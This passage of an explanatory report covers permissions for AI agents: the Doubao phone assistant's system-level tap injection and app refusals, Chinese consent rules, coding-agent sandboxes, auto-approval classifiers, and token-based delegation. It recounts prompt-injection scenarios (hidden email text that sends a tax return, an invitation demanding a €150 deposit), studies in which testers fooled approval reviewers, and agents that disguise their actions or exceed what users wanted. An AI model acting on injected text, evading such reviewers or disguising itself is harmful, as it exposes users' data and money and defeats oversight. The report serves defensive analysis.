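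A named source is easier to hold to account, but Apple has an interest in calling its own proposal detailed. Apple could settle much of the disagreement by publishing what it gave the Commission. Both sides say that Apple wanted to launch Siri AI before rivals had equivalent access, and that the Commission would not approve this.

Apple's chief executive and the EU's technology commissioner held talks at the end of June that an EU spokesperson called "constructive". In November, Apple opened Siri AI to outside app developers in the test version of iOS 27.3. This lets Siri act in more apps, but the German article *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* notes that it gives rival assistants no new access to the iPhone. According to Clubic's *Siri AI va pouvoir agir dans toutes vos applications*, Apple said it was working constructively with the EU but gave no date for Siri AI on European iPhones.

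### Who or what to trust

Android currently relies mainly on trust in the vendor, since Google and the phone makers choose which assistants get deep access. The Commission replaces part of this trust with a certificate and lets the user's choice override it. Apple's proposal would add a check on each request.

The first three might not have protected Ana's tax return. Her mail agent could have come from a company that Google trusts, passed certification and had her full consent, and still have treated the stranger's email as an instruction. Certification would have helped only if it required the agent to ask again before sending the file, and the agent recognised that it needed to ask.

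A broker like Apple's could make that check outside the assistant. If Ana had asked only whether her mail needed attention, the broker could refuse to send an attachment. But if she had asked the assistant to deal with her mail, the broker would have to interpret what she meant, perhaps after reading the same misleading email. Apple calls its proposed agent "AI-native", so it might also be vulnerable to prompt injection. The broker would also let Apple decide what its competitors' assistants may do, the power Article 6(7) is meant to limit.

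Google could use part of this idea without running a second AI. Android could show its own confirmation, with the recipient or the amount, before an app carries out a declared function that sends a file or spends money. The Commission's rule on equal treatment appears to allow this if the check is strictly necessary and also applies to Gemini.

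## The Doubao phone: consent from the user but not from the app

The European order governs which assistants may operate other companies' apps on Android, but gives the app makers little say. In China, app makers have been fighting for a say since December 2025, when ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a phone whose assistant could operate most apps without their developers' agreement.

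### How the assistant got its permission

Doubao Phone Assistant, which uses ByteDance's Doubao model, first ran on the Nubia M153. ZTE sold the phone in small numbers from 1 December 2025 as a technology preview. A user could ask the assistant to find the best price for a product. According to HK01's *豆包AI手機遭微信阿里限制？*, it would search several shopping apps, compare the offers, collect coupons and order from the cheapest one, leaving sensitive steps such as payment to the user.

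The assistant does this through screen automation. Technical experts cited in Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* said the phone lets the assistant simulate touches with INJECT_EVENTS, a permission normally reserved for the manufacturer's system components. In a statement on Weibo, the Doubao team acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS is a system-level permission but denied any malicious hacking.

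According to the Android Developers documentation, Android grants "signature" permissions only to apps signed with the same certificate as the software that declared them. Android itself declares INJECT_EVENTS, and the phone maker signs its own version of Android, so ZTE could give the permission to ByteDance's assistant. The developer of an ordinary app doesn't have ZTE's signing key and would have to use an accessibility service instead, as Volcengine's *Android中InjectInputEvent方法的使用* advises.

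Android never asks the user about the INJECT_EVENTS permission, so any consent Ana gives on such a phone goes to ByteDance's software. With Google's Computer Control, Android at least asks her which apps the assistant may operate.

A developer's post, 技术栈's *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT*, reports that the assistant also uses a separate permission to capture "secure" video output. If this is right, an app might not be able to hide a page from the assistant with the setting that normally blocks screenshots and screen recording.

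### Telling the agent from its user

Android delivers simulated taps to an app through the same channel as real ones, on the same phone and in the same logged-in account. Unlike a call to a declared app function, a simulated tap has no field for the name of the agent that made it. To tell whether an agent is tapping, the app's developer has to guess from signs such as unnatural timing or the model of the phone.

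Fraud detection systems already look for such signs because criminals also use simulated input. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) reports that within days of the launch, WeChat warned M153 users and logged some of them out, while Taobao and Alipay showed them prompts. *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口* (杨, 2026) adds Meituan, China Construction Bank and Agricultural Bank of China to the list. According to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing risk controls. This is plausible for the first few days, though WeChat's owner, Tencent, later refused the assistant openly.

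Guessing also produces false alarms. In September 2026, Tencent's game Honor of Kings threw out players who were using ByteDance's second phone, the NaviX Ultra. 世界新聞網's *搭載豆包手機助手 NaviX Ultra玩「王者榮耀」遭無預警封號 官方致歉* describes a reporter who had not turned on the phone-operation feature but still got a one-minute ban for using "third-party auxiliary tools". The Doubao team said its assistant had done nothing in the game. Tencent was still investigating, but its software may have been reacting to the phone itself.

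### From withdrawal to a refusal list

ByteDance quickly announced limits on the assistant. It stopped the assistant from operating financial apps and from claiming rewards that apps intend for human users, and restricted its use in games. Wallstreetcn's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest* (2025) dates the announcement to 5 December, while Tech Edition (2025) dates it to 6 December.

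The consumer version came out on 14 September 2026, with phone operation still in beta. ByteDance also published SAEP, a protocol that lets developers declare what the assistant may do in their apps. A developer can forbid everything, or only certain operations such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content. These choices could be more useful than a plain yes or no. For example, a mail app could let an agent read messages but not send them, which would have kept Ana's tax return from leaving through that app. SAEP works only if ByteDance's assistant obeys it, and TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) reports only that ByteDance says it will.

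For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only system apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose developers had agreed (董, 2026, *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择*). Then, on 14 October, ByteDance began gradually letting it operate apps whose developers had not refused, based on its own assessment of their risk. Developers can still refuse at any time.

By that day, 155 apps had refused the assistant access. 萬 counts 66 from Tencent and its affiliates, including WeChat, and 23 from the Alibaba group, including Taobao, in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*. The rest included apps from banks and phone carriers, as well as the rival AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi. A week later the list had grown to 166, and ByteDance itself restricted the assistant in banking, payment and credit apps, according to 联合早报's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力*.

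The new default mainly affects small developers. Tencent has lawyers who read ByteDance's announcements, but the sole maintainer of a bus timetable app may never have heard of SAEP. 虎嗅网's *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026) doubts that a developer's silence legally counts as consent. But 杨 points out that if every developer has to opt in, agents will be unable to use many small apps because nobody has the money or time to adapt them.

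### The user's choice and the app's duties

The argument for letting users decide is based on seeing the agent as a tool. Liu Xiaochun, a law professor quoted by China Daily (2025), considers an agent's access to other apps a lawful expression of the user's intent if the user has explicitly authorised it and the agent follows personal information rules. 冀 (2026), in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算*, gives the example of a person booking a flight. If the agent also needed the airline app's permission, she could lawfully press the search button herself, but an agent pressing it on her instructions without that permission would break the law. People who find apps hard to use, such as many older or disabled people, would lose the most.

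App makers can reply that a user consents only for herself. They also have duties to the people she deals with and must detect fraud. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist quoted by SMU, was surprised that ZTE had granted system-level access without app developers' consent, and asked who would answer for an agent's errors. But app makers also have commercial reasons to refuse agents access. 宁 (2026), in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*, reports on a seminar at Fudan University where two lawyers said that business interests were the real motive for blocking agents and that security was often just the public explanation.

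For **a bank transfer**, the bank has a stronger case for restricting the agent than Ana has for using it. The money is hers, but the bank has to recognise when someone else is moving it, and an agent's taps make that harder. The agent may also see verification codes. If it sends money to the wrong account, it may be impossible to reverse the transfer, and 联合早报 reports that there are no mature rules for dividing the loss between bank, user and technology company. Even the seminar's supporters of user choice accepted an extra check for payments. As with the taxi payment, requiring Ana's fingerprint would protect her better than trying to detect the agent. The bank has a weaker case for banning an agent that only looks up her balance, although that agent would still see sensitive data.

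A private chat includes another person, who has not agreed to let Doubao read it. If Ana asks Doubao to summarise a conversation, her friend's messages may leave the phone in the screenshots. Tencent's chairman, Ma Huateng, called sending phone screens to the cloud extremely unsafe and irresponsible, according to 世界新聞網's *AI權限爭議後 豆包新款手機下季亮相*. ByteDance replied that it does not store the data it processes in the cloud or train models on it. Her friend presumably knows that Ana could show the messages to someone else, but few people would expect a company's servers to process them routinely.

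KrASIA's *WeChat opens the door to phone-based AI agents, on its own terms* describes an alternative in which assistants from phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi send a request to WeChat's internal agent, which carries it out and returns the result. This keeps more of the conversation under WeChat's control and means less data needs to leave it, but the friend still hasn't consented to an agent reading the messages. Concern for the friend therefore justifies limits on copying and automatic replies, and WeChat should apply those limits to its own agent too. It already restricts that agent somewhat, by not letting it send mass messages or post to a user's feed. But concern for the friend is a poor reason to stop an outside agent from sending a message that Ana has dictated.

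**A price comparison** gives the app's owner the least reason to refuse. Ana could open three shopping apps and compare the prices herself, and nobody else's private messages are involved. The shops would lose some of their power to steer her through rankings and advertisements, but they have no duty to make her look at advertisements. They have better grounds to object to fake clicks, floods of automated requests and agents that collect rewards meant for people, but they could forbid all of these without banning comparisons. ByteDance also has its own shopping and advertising business, as 萬 notes, so it may have a commercial interest in which shop its assistant chooses for Ana.

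In a US case about a similar shopping agent, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. A judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the computer-hacking law because the users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's platform, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports. Later that month, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The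 August ruling supports treating an agent as the user's tool, but it does not settle the lawsuit or require Amazon to allow agents.

### Chinese rules on dual authorisation

Chinese lawyers call the opposite approach "dual authorisation": an agent needs permission from both the user and the app. According to 冀, Chinese courts developed it in individual disputes over users' data by interpreting a general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. In December 2025, an industry guideline applied it to agents that work across a phone and the cloud. 杨 reports that under the guideline, agents should also identify themselves and use standard interfaces. Such guidelines aren't legally binding, but 杨 reports that the Guangzhou Internet Court accepted dual authorisation on 30 April 2026 in an interim order in China's first unfair-competition case about an AI agent.

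Several official documents followed, most of them not binding:

- The Cyberspace Administration and other departments issued opinions on the use of agents on 8 May 2026. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* describes them as a policy document that sets out principles and risk categories.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation approved seven standards for connecting agents, including a system of identity codes. They are guiding technical documents, according to 天极网's *各自为战vs统一协同*, so companies don't have to follow them unless another rule requires it.
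- In August, the Payment and Clearing Association launched a self-regulatory pact on agents in finance. Work on a mandatory national standard began around the same time, 杨 reports.

The most important document is a November notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses phones to connect to Chinese networks. The notice covers devices with a preinstalled agent. According to 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规*, app stores should get developers to declare by electronic signature whether agents may call their apps, and nobody may force a call without the developer's declared consent. The notice is not a statute, but phone makers can hardly ignore it because they need the ministry's licence.

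This seems to conflict with SAEP, under which a developer's silence has counted as permission since October. Much depends on whether "calling" an app includes tapping its buttons on the screen. If it does, ByteDance would have to go back to the rule it followed during the first 30 days. 天极网 gives no date for the notice to take effect.

冀, writing a month before the notice, argued that dual authorisation should not become a general rule. Under China's data laws, the consent that matters is that of the person whose information it is, not of the company that stores it. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as amended in 2025, prohibits obtaining another company's data by improper means such as fraud or getting around technical protections, but doesn't require the company's advance permission. This argument about the statutes is strong, but an agent that disguises its taps to get past WeChat's block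 may well be getting around a technical protection, so even this law may leave apps with considerable power to refuse.

The ministry also says in its notice that agents on these phones should have a unique identity code based on the new standards. If agents passed this code to the apps they operate, a bank could ask for a fingerprint only when an agent is acting, and Honor of Kings could identify agents from the code instead of guessing. But Taobao could also use the code to allow an agent from its owner, Alibaba, and block Doubao. Zhai Wei, a law professor at the Fudan seminar, argued that a dominant platform that refuses outside agents without good reason may be breaking China's Anti-Monopoly Law. To use that law against Taobao, ByteDance would first have to prove that Taobao is dominant, which another speaker described as relatively hard in China.

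## Coding agents and OpenClaw: sandboxes built by the agent's developer

ByteDance could give its assistant deep access because ZTE controlled the phone's operating system. Most agent developers have no such partner. When Ana installs a coding agent, it runs under her account, and her laptop has no setting that limits the agent to changing one project. The agent's developer has to build that limit from the tools that the operating system offers to any program.

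In Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the runtime keeps the user's full authority but can run each of the model's shell commands inside a sandbox. The sandbox's limits also apply to any program the command starts, such as a test program or a package manager.

### Seatbelt, bubblewrap and seccomp

On macOS, Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. The runtime supplies rules about files and connections, and macOS enforces them while the command runs. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a tool that starts a process with a restricted view of the file system. Codex adds seccomp, which filters the requests a program can make to the kernel. In Claude Code, seccomp is optional and blocks certain local connections between programs. Codex moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115, but its command for testing the Linux sandbox still accepts the name of Landlock, a Linux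 mechanism that lets a program restrict its own access to files.

The defaults below come from Anthropic's sandbox documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and the Windows account discussed afterwards.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap, optional seccomp | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Windows | Only inside WSL | Its own Windows sandbox, or the Linux one inside WSL |
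| What a sandboxed command can change | The project folder and temporary files | The project folder and temporary files |
| What it can read | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| Network | No hosts until someone approves them | Off |

The first row matters most because a new Codex user gets limits that the operating system enforces, while a new Claude Code user depends on Claude Code's own checks until they turn the sandbox on. Even after they do, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing. A stricter setting makes it exit instead.

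Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. It doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, its MCP servers or its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). If Ana blocks a folder for sandboxed commands, Claude Code's file-reading tool can still read files in it unless she adds a separate permission rule. OpenAI says the Codex sandbox covers both Codex's built-in file operations and the commands Codex starts.

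Some tools don't work in these sandboxes. Docker, which many developers use to run software in containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from inside it. Users can exempt these tools, which then run with full access. By default, a project's settings file can also add exemptions, so whoever wrote the project can loosen the restrictions on Ana's agent. She can prevent this with a stricter startup option.

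### Two extra accounts on Windows

In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains why OpenAI found Codex harder to sandbox on Windows. AppContainer suits apps whose required access is known in advance, whereas a coding agent may run Git, Python or any other tool. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated the agent from the user's project and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it. A third mechanism, integrity levels, would have opened the project folder to every low-trust program on the PC.

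The first prototype did not need administrator rights. OpenAI created an artificial security identifier and ran each command with a token that let it change a file only if both the user and the new identifier had permission. Windows could then block changes outside the project folder.

Restricting network access was harder. The prototype set variables that pointed programs to a dead address, but any program could ignore them. Windows Firewall could have enforced a block, but its rules can't target the extra identifier in a token. A rule for Ana's account would have cut off Ana as well, and a rule for Python would have blocked her own Python scripts.

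OpenAI solved this by creating two local accounts and using the firewall to block one of them from the internet. Codex runs each command under one of these accounts, still with the restricted token. Setup requires administrator rights to create the accounts and firewall rules. It also gives the new accounts read access to Ana's files, which separate accounts lack by default. InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) covered this design in June, before the stable release of MXC, which Codex now supports.

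### Installing one package

Suppose Ana's coding agent needs a new package from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. Installing it downloads the files and may also run scripts written by the package's author, someone Ana has probably never heard of.

Ana uses Claude Code with the sandbox on, in the mode that runs sandboxed commands without asking, so the command starts immediately. npm can save the package in the project folder, but it can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. npm's server isn't on the proxy's list of approved hosts, so Claude Code asks Ana, who can approve it for this session or permanently. Once she does, the installation continues, and the package's scripts run inside the same sandbox. They can't change files elsewhere on the laptop, but by default they can read most of them.

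If npm also needs to write to a folder outside the project, that step fails. The agent may then ask to repeat the command without the sandbox. If Ana agrees, the package's scripts run with all her authority. An old rule that always allows npm commands may also approve the unsandboxed retry without asking her. Allowing writes to that one folder in the sandbox's settings would be safer.

In Codex, the network is off, so the agent has to ask before it can download anything. If Ana lets the command run outside the sandbox, the scripts run outside it too. She could instead turn on network access inside the sandbox and use the separate filtering feature to permit only npm's server. Without the filtering, commands could contact any host. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex avoids some of these problems because it installs packages in a setup phase and, by default, cuts off the network before the agent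 starts work.

The package remains in the project. The sandbox still applies when the agent runs the tests, but if Ana starts the program herself from an ordinary terminal, the package runs with her full authority. Both products stop sandboxed commands from changing some files that could later run code or loosen the limits, such as Git's settings and the agent's own. They can't protect the source code in the same way, because the agent has to be able to edit it.

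### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic says a sandbox needs to limit both files and the network. If it limited only files, a hijacked agent could read Ana's login keys and send them to a stranger. If it limited only the network, the agent could alter a program that Ana later runs outside the sandbox, where the network is open.

By default, the sandbox protects private files mainly by restricting network access. A sandboxed command can read nearly everything, so Ana's tax return stays private only if the command can't send it anywhere. Each approved host weakens this protection. The proxy normally checks a host's name without looking inside the encrypted connection, so it can't distinguish a routine upload from a stolen file. Anthropic warns that approving a site as broad as github.com can let private data out.

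Users can instead limit what a command reads. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that can hide password files within a project or give commands only the system files they need. Claude Code can block all reads from the home folder except the project. It can also mask a login token by giving the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token only in requests to hosts the user has chosen. This resembles Hardy's capability, because the command can use the token at certain hosts without holding it. However, masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy read encrypted traffic, and on a Mac, masking blocks credential files entirely.

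A virtual machine is stronger because it gives the agent a separate kernel and can hold the whole agent, including the file tools and MCP servers that Claude Code's own sandbox leaves out. But the agent can reach anything Ana puts inside. OpenAI likewise warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox in a development container, which shares the host's kernel, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex login. A coding agent needs the project, its tools and usually some logins, so the virtual machine mainly protects the rest of the laptop.

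### How people answer permission prompts

Sandboxes also reduce how often agents ask users for permission. The software vendor TrueFoundry reports that Anthropic's internal tests of its sandbox in October 2025 showed 84% fewer permission prompts. This figure measures convenience, not how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped.

The prompts that remain may not protect people much. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. This could mean that most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, so they do read some of its questions. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a standing permission that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, often for a tool such as Python that can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with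 permission checks off.

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly through a research vendor. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in an artificial environment, without telling them the study was about permissions. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

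The testers weren't risking their own files, so Ana might be more careful on her own laptop. They were also paid, which may have encouraged them to keep going. These circumstances less easily explain the decline over a session, which supports asking fewer questions.

### Letting a model approve

Anthropic (auto mode) and OpenAI (Auto-review) now offer a second model that answers the prompts for the user. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The sandbox is still off by default, so a typical new session relies on a model's judgement instead of limits that the operating system could enforce.

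Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode reviews the agent's actions. Reading files and editing the project need no review. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, then a slower stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. Arguments in that material therefore can't persuade it to approve an action.

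Such a classifier would probably have stopped Ana's mail agent from sending her tax return, because she had only asked whether anything needed attention. A vaguer request would have been harder for the classifier to judge, as it would for Apple's proposed broker.

Anthropic found that in most of its mistakes, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In the original tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

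In the August study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then attacked the classifier with its own test cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions flagged by its safety system, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people choose their own mode and may use manual approval for riskier work.

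Codex's reviewer checks a smaller share of the agent's actions because most stay inside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

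In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of the most serious prompt injections. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases where testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They don't expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees. The reviewer also never checks harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox.

A comparison by the testing company Trajectory Labs helps to separate the reviewer's contribution from the model's. Anthropic commissioned the test, which made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model:

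| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The reviewer made a large difference for Codex. For Claude Code, the models had already resisted nearly every attack, so the zero is little evidence of how well auto mode works. The attacks were also a fixed set developed against an older Claude model, and an attacker who could adapt to the reviewer might do better. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

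*Ajar* (2026), an independent study, tested auto mode by getting the agent to propose particular actions. When the researchers put the instruction in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every action they tried. This is consistent with the classifier's aim of respecting what the user asks for, although Anthropic says it should never approve leaking secrets. The classifier therefore depends on the runtime to identify who is speaking, a weakness that error rates alone don't show. It would be little help in OpenClaw's group chats, where strangers' messages counted as the owner's.

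An easier alternative is to write the limits in a file and ask the agent to follow them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested this with four coding agents and one shared file of rules. Most of the boundary violations came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Claude Code stopped or asked a person in the cases recorded for it, and never used a login token it had found. The same file can therefore work well with one agent and poorly with another, so Ana would need to test it again whenever she changed models.

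### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Zhao and colleagues attacked through email and chat, does more than a coding agent. It can manage email and calendars, run shell commands, control smart-home devices and trade shares. To do this, it needs access to its owner's files, logins for those services and keys for the language model. Pirch and colleagues consider OpenClaw and similar agents the most exposed publicly available agents they know of. OpenClaw's GitHub repository had more than 360,000 stars, a measure of interest, five months after its first version.

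By the time of the study, public databases listed more than 100 security flaws in OpenClaw, including 5 critical and 41 high-severity ones. The count is partly due to OpenClaw's popularity, since many researchers look for flaws in popular open-source software. But a serious flaw could do severe harm, because the same program has access to its owner's logins, messages and files.

OpenClaw's extensions, called skills, are another source of risk. A skill describes how to do a task and can include programs. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. A phone user can deny a malicious weather app access to contacts, but OpenClaw has no comparable permissions to stop a weather skill from reading email.

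Pirch and colleagues rated OpenClaw's sandboxing as partial, meaning it covers only some entry points or needs extra configuration. They found no network filtering or system logging.

Other developers have built safer versions of OpenClaw. IronClaw runs many of its tools in WebAssembly, a format that lets the runtime control everything the code can reach. Those tools can open only the workspace and contact only approved web addresses, but these limits don't apply to tools that come through an MCP server. Nvidia's NemoClaw leaves the agent largely unchanged but runs all of it inside a sandbox, filters its network traffic, restricts its file access and keeps logins out of its direct reach. Of the four agents in the study, NemoClaw had the most complete sandboxing and network filtering, although a malicious skill could still replace a tool that the agent trusts. On Windows, OpenClaw itself can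 use MXC.

Some owners have gone further and given their agent its own computer, such as a Mac mini. This protects the files on the owner's main computer and makes the agent easy to switch off. It does much less to protect the accounts that the agent uses. Zhao and colleagues' attacks worked even though OpenClaw ran on a virtual machine. A mail agent on a Mac mini could still forward the tax return from Ana's sent mail, just as one on an iPhone could.

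### Limits that need the operating system

On macOS and Linux, developers can use existing tools such as Seatbelt and bubblewrap to restrict which files and hosts a command can reach. Giving the agent its own identity is harder. A command sandboxed this way still runs under Ana's account, so it is hard to tell from the system's records whether she or her agent ran it. The runtime has its own log, but an agent that takes over the runtime can change that log.

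The developer also doesn't control the screen. Claude Code operates other apps on Ana's own desktop, outside the sandbox, after asking her about each app. The developer can't give it a separate desktop, like a Windows agent workspace, unless the operating system provides one. The developer's own permission prompts also can't be as secure as one that the system draws where an agent can't click.

A runtime that writes sandbox rules for each command could give sub-agents less access by writing stricter rules for their commands, without changes to the operating system. Anthropic instead applies the same sandbox settings to a Claude Code session and all its sub-agents, so the sub-agent that only runs Ana's tests can contact any host she has approved for the whole session. If her session is in auto mode, that also overrides any other permission mode set for a sub-agent, according to *Claude Code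 Complete User Handbook*.

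## Delegation: passing on part of an agent's authority

The coding agent can give its test runner less authority than it has itself only if it can divide that authority. Permissions tied to Ana's account are hard to divide because every program running under the account gets all of them. Hardy's capabilities are easier to divide because each one covers a particular resource and particular operations.

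A capability can also carry conditions, such as an expiry time, and a program that holds it can't turn it into a capability for anything else. Systems prevent forgery in two ways. The kernel can keep the object in its own memory and give the program only a number that refers to it, or an issuer can protect a token with cryptography so that unauthorised changes make it invalid.

Attenuation has an exact form. Let A(x) be the set of actions that agent x's capabilities permit. Delegation is attenuated if A(child) is a subset of A(parent), so that the child can do nothing with its capabilities that the parent couldn't do with its own. For a sub-agent, the full rule also takes account of the task and the system's policy:

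```
A(sub-agent) ⊆ A(parent) ∩ R(task) ∩ P(system)
expiry(sub-agent) ≤ expiry(parent)
```

R is the set of actions requested for the task, P is the set the system's policy allows, and ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in every set. Suppose the coding agent can change the project folder and download packages. It requests both for its test runner, but the policy gives test runners no network access, so the test runner can only change the folder. If the coding agent's own access ends at six o'clock, the test runner's must end by then too.

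### What operating systems can already pass on

On macOS and Linux, a program that opens a file gets a file descriptor, a small number that refers to the kernel's record of the open file. The program can send the descriptor to another process, which can then use the file even if it has no permission to open it by name. If the sender opened the file only for reading, the receiver can't write through that descriptor.

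This is close to a pure capability, but it confines a sub-agent only if the sub-agent has no other way to open files. A sub-agent that runs under Ana's account can ignore the descriptor and open her tax return by name. Capsicum, a capability system in FreeBSD, prevents this with a "capability mode". A process in this mode can't leave it or open files by their absolute paths, and every process it starts is also in the mode. It has to work with the descriptors it already holds or later receives. Before passing it a descriptor, its parent can remove some of the descriptor's rights, such as the right to write.

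macOS, Windows and the standard Linux kernel don't include Capsicum. A team on macOS or Linux can get part of the effect by putting the sub-agent in a sandbox and handing it open files from outside.

Android lets an app share a single item, such as a photo, without exposing the rest of its storage. The grant normally ends when the receiving app finishes the task it opened the item for, although the sharing app can offer lasting access. On macOS, a sandboxed app normally loses access to a user-selected file when it quits, but it can save a security-scoped bookmark that restores its access at the next launch.

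On Windows, a parent process can start a child with a restricted token, whose extra identifiers limit access as they do for Codex's commands. If the child creates another restricted token, Windows keeps only the extra identifiers that are on both the child's list and the new one, so access can only shrink along the chain.

A file picker, like the one on the Mac, treats Ana's selection of a file as permission to access it. This works only if she makes the selection herself, because an agent that can click in the picker can select a file without her.

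| Mechanism | What it can limit | What it can't limit |
|---|---|---|
| Open file descriptor | One file, for reading or writing | How long the receiver keeps it |
| Capsicum descriptor | One file or folder, and the exact operations on it | How long the receiver keeps it |
| Android temporary grant | Reading or writing one shared item, until the sharing app withdraws it | What the receiver does with a copy |
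| macOS security-scoped bookmark | One file or folder, optionally read-only | Access by a set time; it is also a poor way to share with another developer's agent |
| Windows restricted token | Every file the process tries to open, through access lists | Time or, on its own, the network |
| File picker | The items that the user selects | Later use of their contents |

None of these mechanisms can limit an agent to reading one calendar for ten minutes and spending nothing. The kernel controls files and processes, but Ana's appointments and payments are on companies' servers, usually behind a login that gives access to the whole account.

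### One calendar token, step by step

Macaroons can express such limits. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed these tokens to be as efficient and easy to deploy as web cookies. A holder can add restrictions, called caveats, to a macaroon before passing it on, without contacting the issuer.

The construction uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. In a macaroon, each code becomes the key for the next caveat:

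```
s₀ = HMAC(K, id)
sₙ = HMAC(sₙ₋₁, cₙ)
```

K is the issuer's secret, id identifies the token, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the caveats. The finished token contains the id, the caveats in plain text and only the last code.

Suppose a token service on Ana's laptop holds K, together with her logins for her calendars and for payments. It runs under an account that her agents can't access, since an agent that read K could make any token it liked. At 09:00 on 1 December, the service issues Ana's assistant a token for her calendars and payments, with two caveats:

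- c₁: the time is before 09:00 on 31 December
- c₂: total spending is at most €200

The service calculates s₀, s₁ and s₂, and gives the assistant the id, the two caveats and s₂.

At 14:00 on 10 December, Ana asks for a free hour next week. The assistant starts a sub-agent to look for one, and the assistant's runtime adds three caveats:

- c₃: calendar requests only read the Work calendar
- c₄: the time is before 14:10 on 10 December
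- c₅: total spending is at most €0

The runtime uses s₂ as the key to calculate s₃, then calculates s₄ and s₅ the same way. It gives the sub-agent the id, all five caveats and s₅, but keeps s₂ to itself. The runtime doesn't need K or a connection to the token service to do this.

At 14:05, the sub-agent asks to read next week's entries in the Work calendar. The token service starts from K, recalculates the chain and gets the same s₅, which shows that nobody has altered the token. The service then checks the five caveats. The request comes before both deadlines, only reads the Work calendar and spends nothing, so it fetches the entries.

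At 14:06, the sub-agent reads an invitation with hidden text that tells it to pay a €150 deposit. Its payment request satisfies the €200 limit in c₂ but not the zero limit in c₅, so the service refuses it. If the sub-agent deletes c₅ from its token, the service's calculation ends at s₄, which doesn't match the s₅ in the token. The sub-agent can't supply s₄ because it would have to work backwards from s₅.

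Adding a more generous caveat doesn't expand a token's authority, because a request has to satisfy every caveat. For example, Madden (2024) notes in slides on deploying macaroons that a token expires at the earliest of its original expiry time and any added later.

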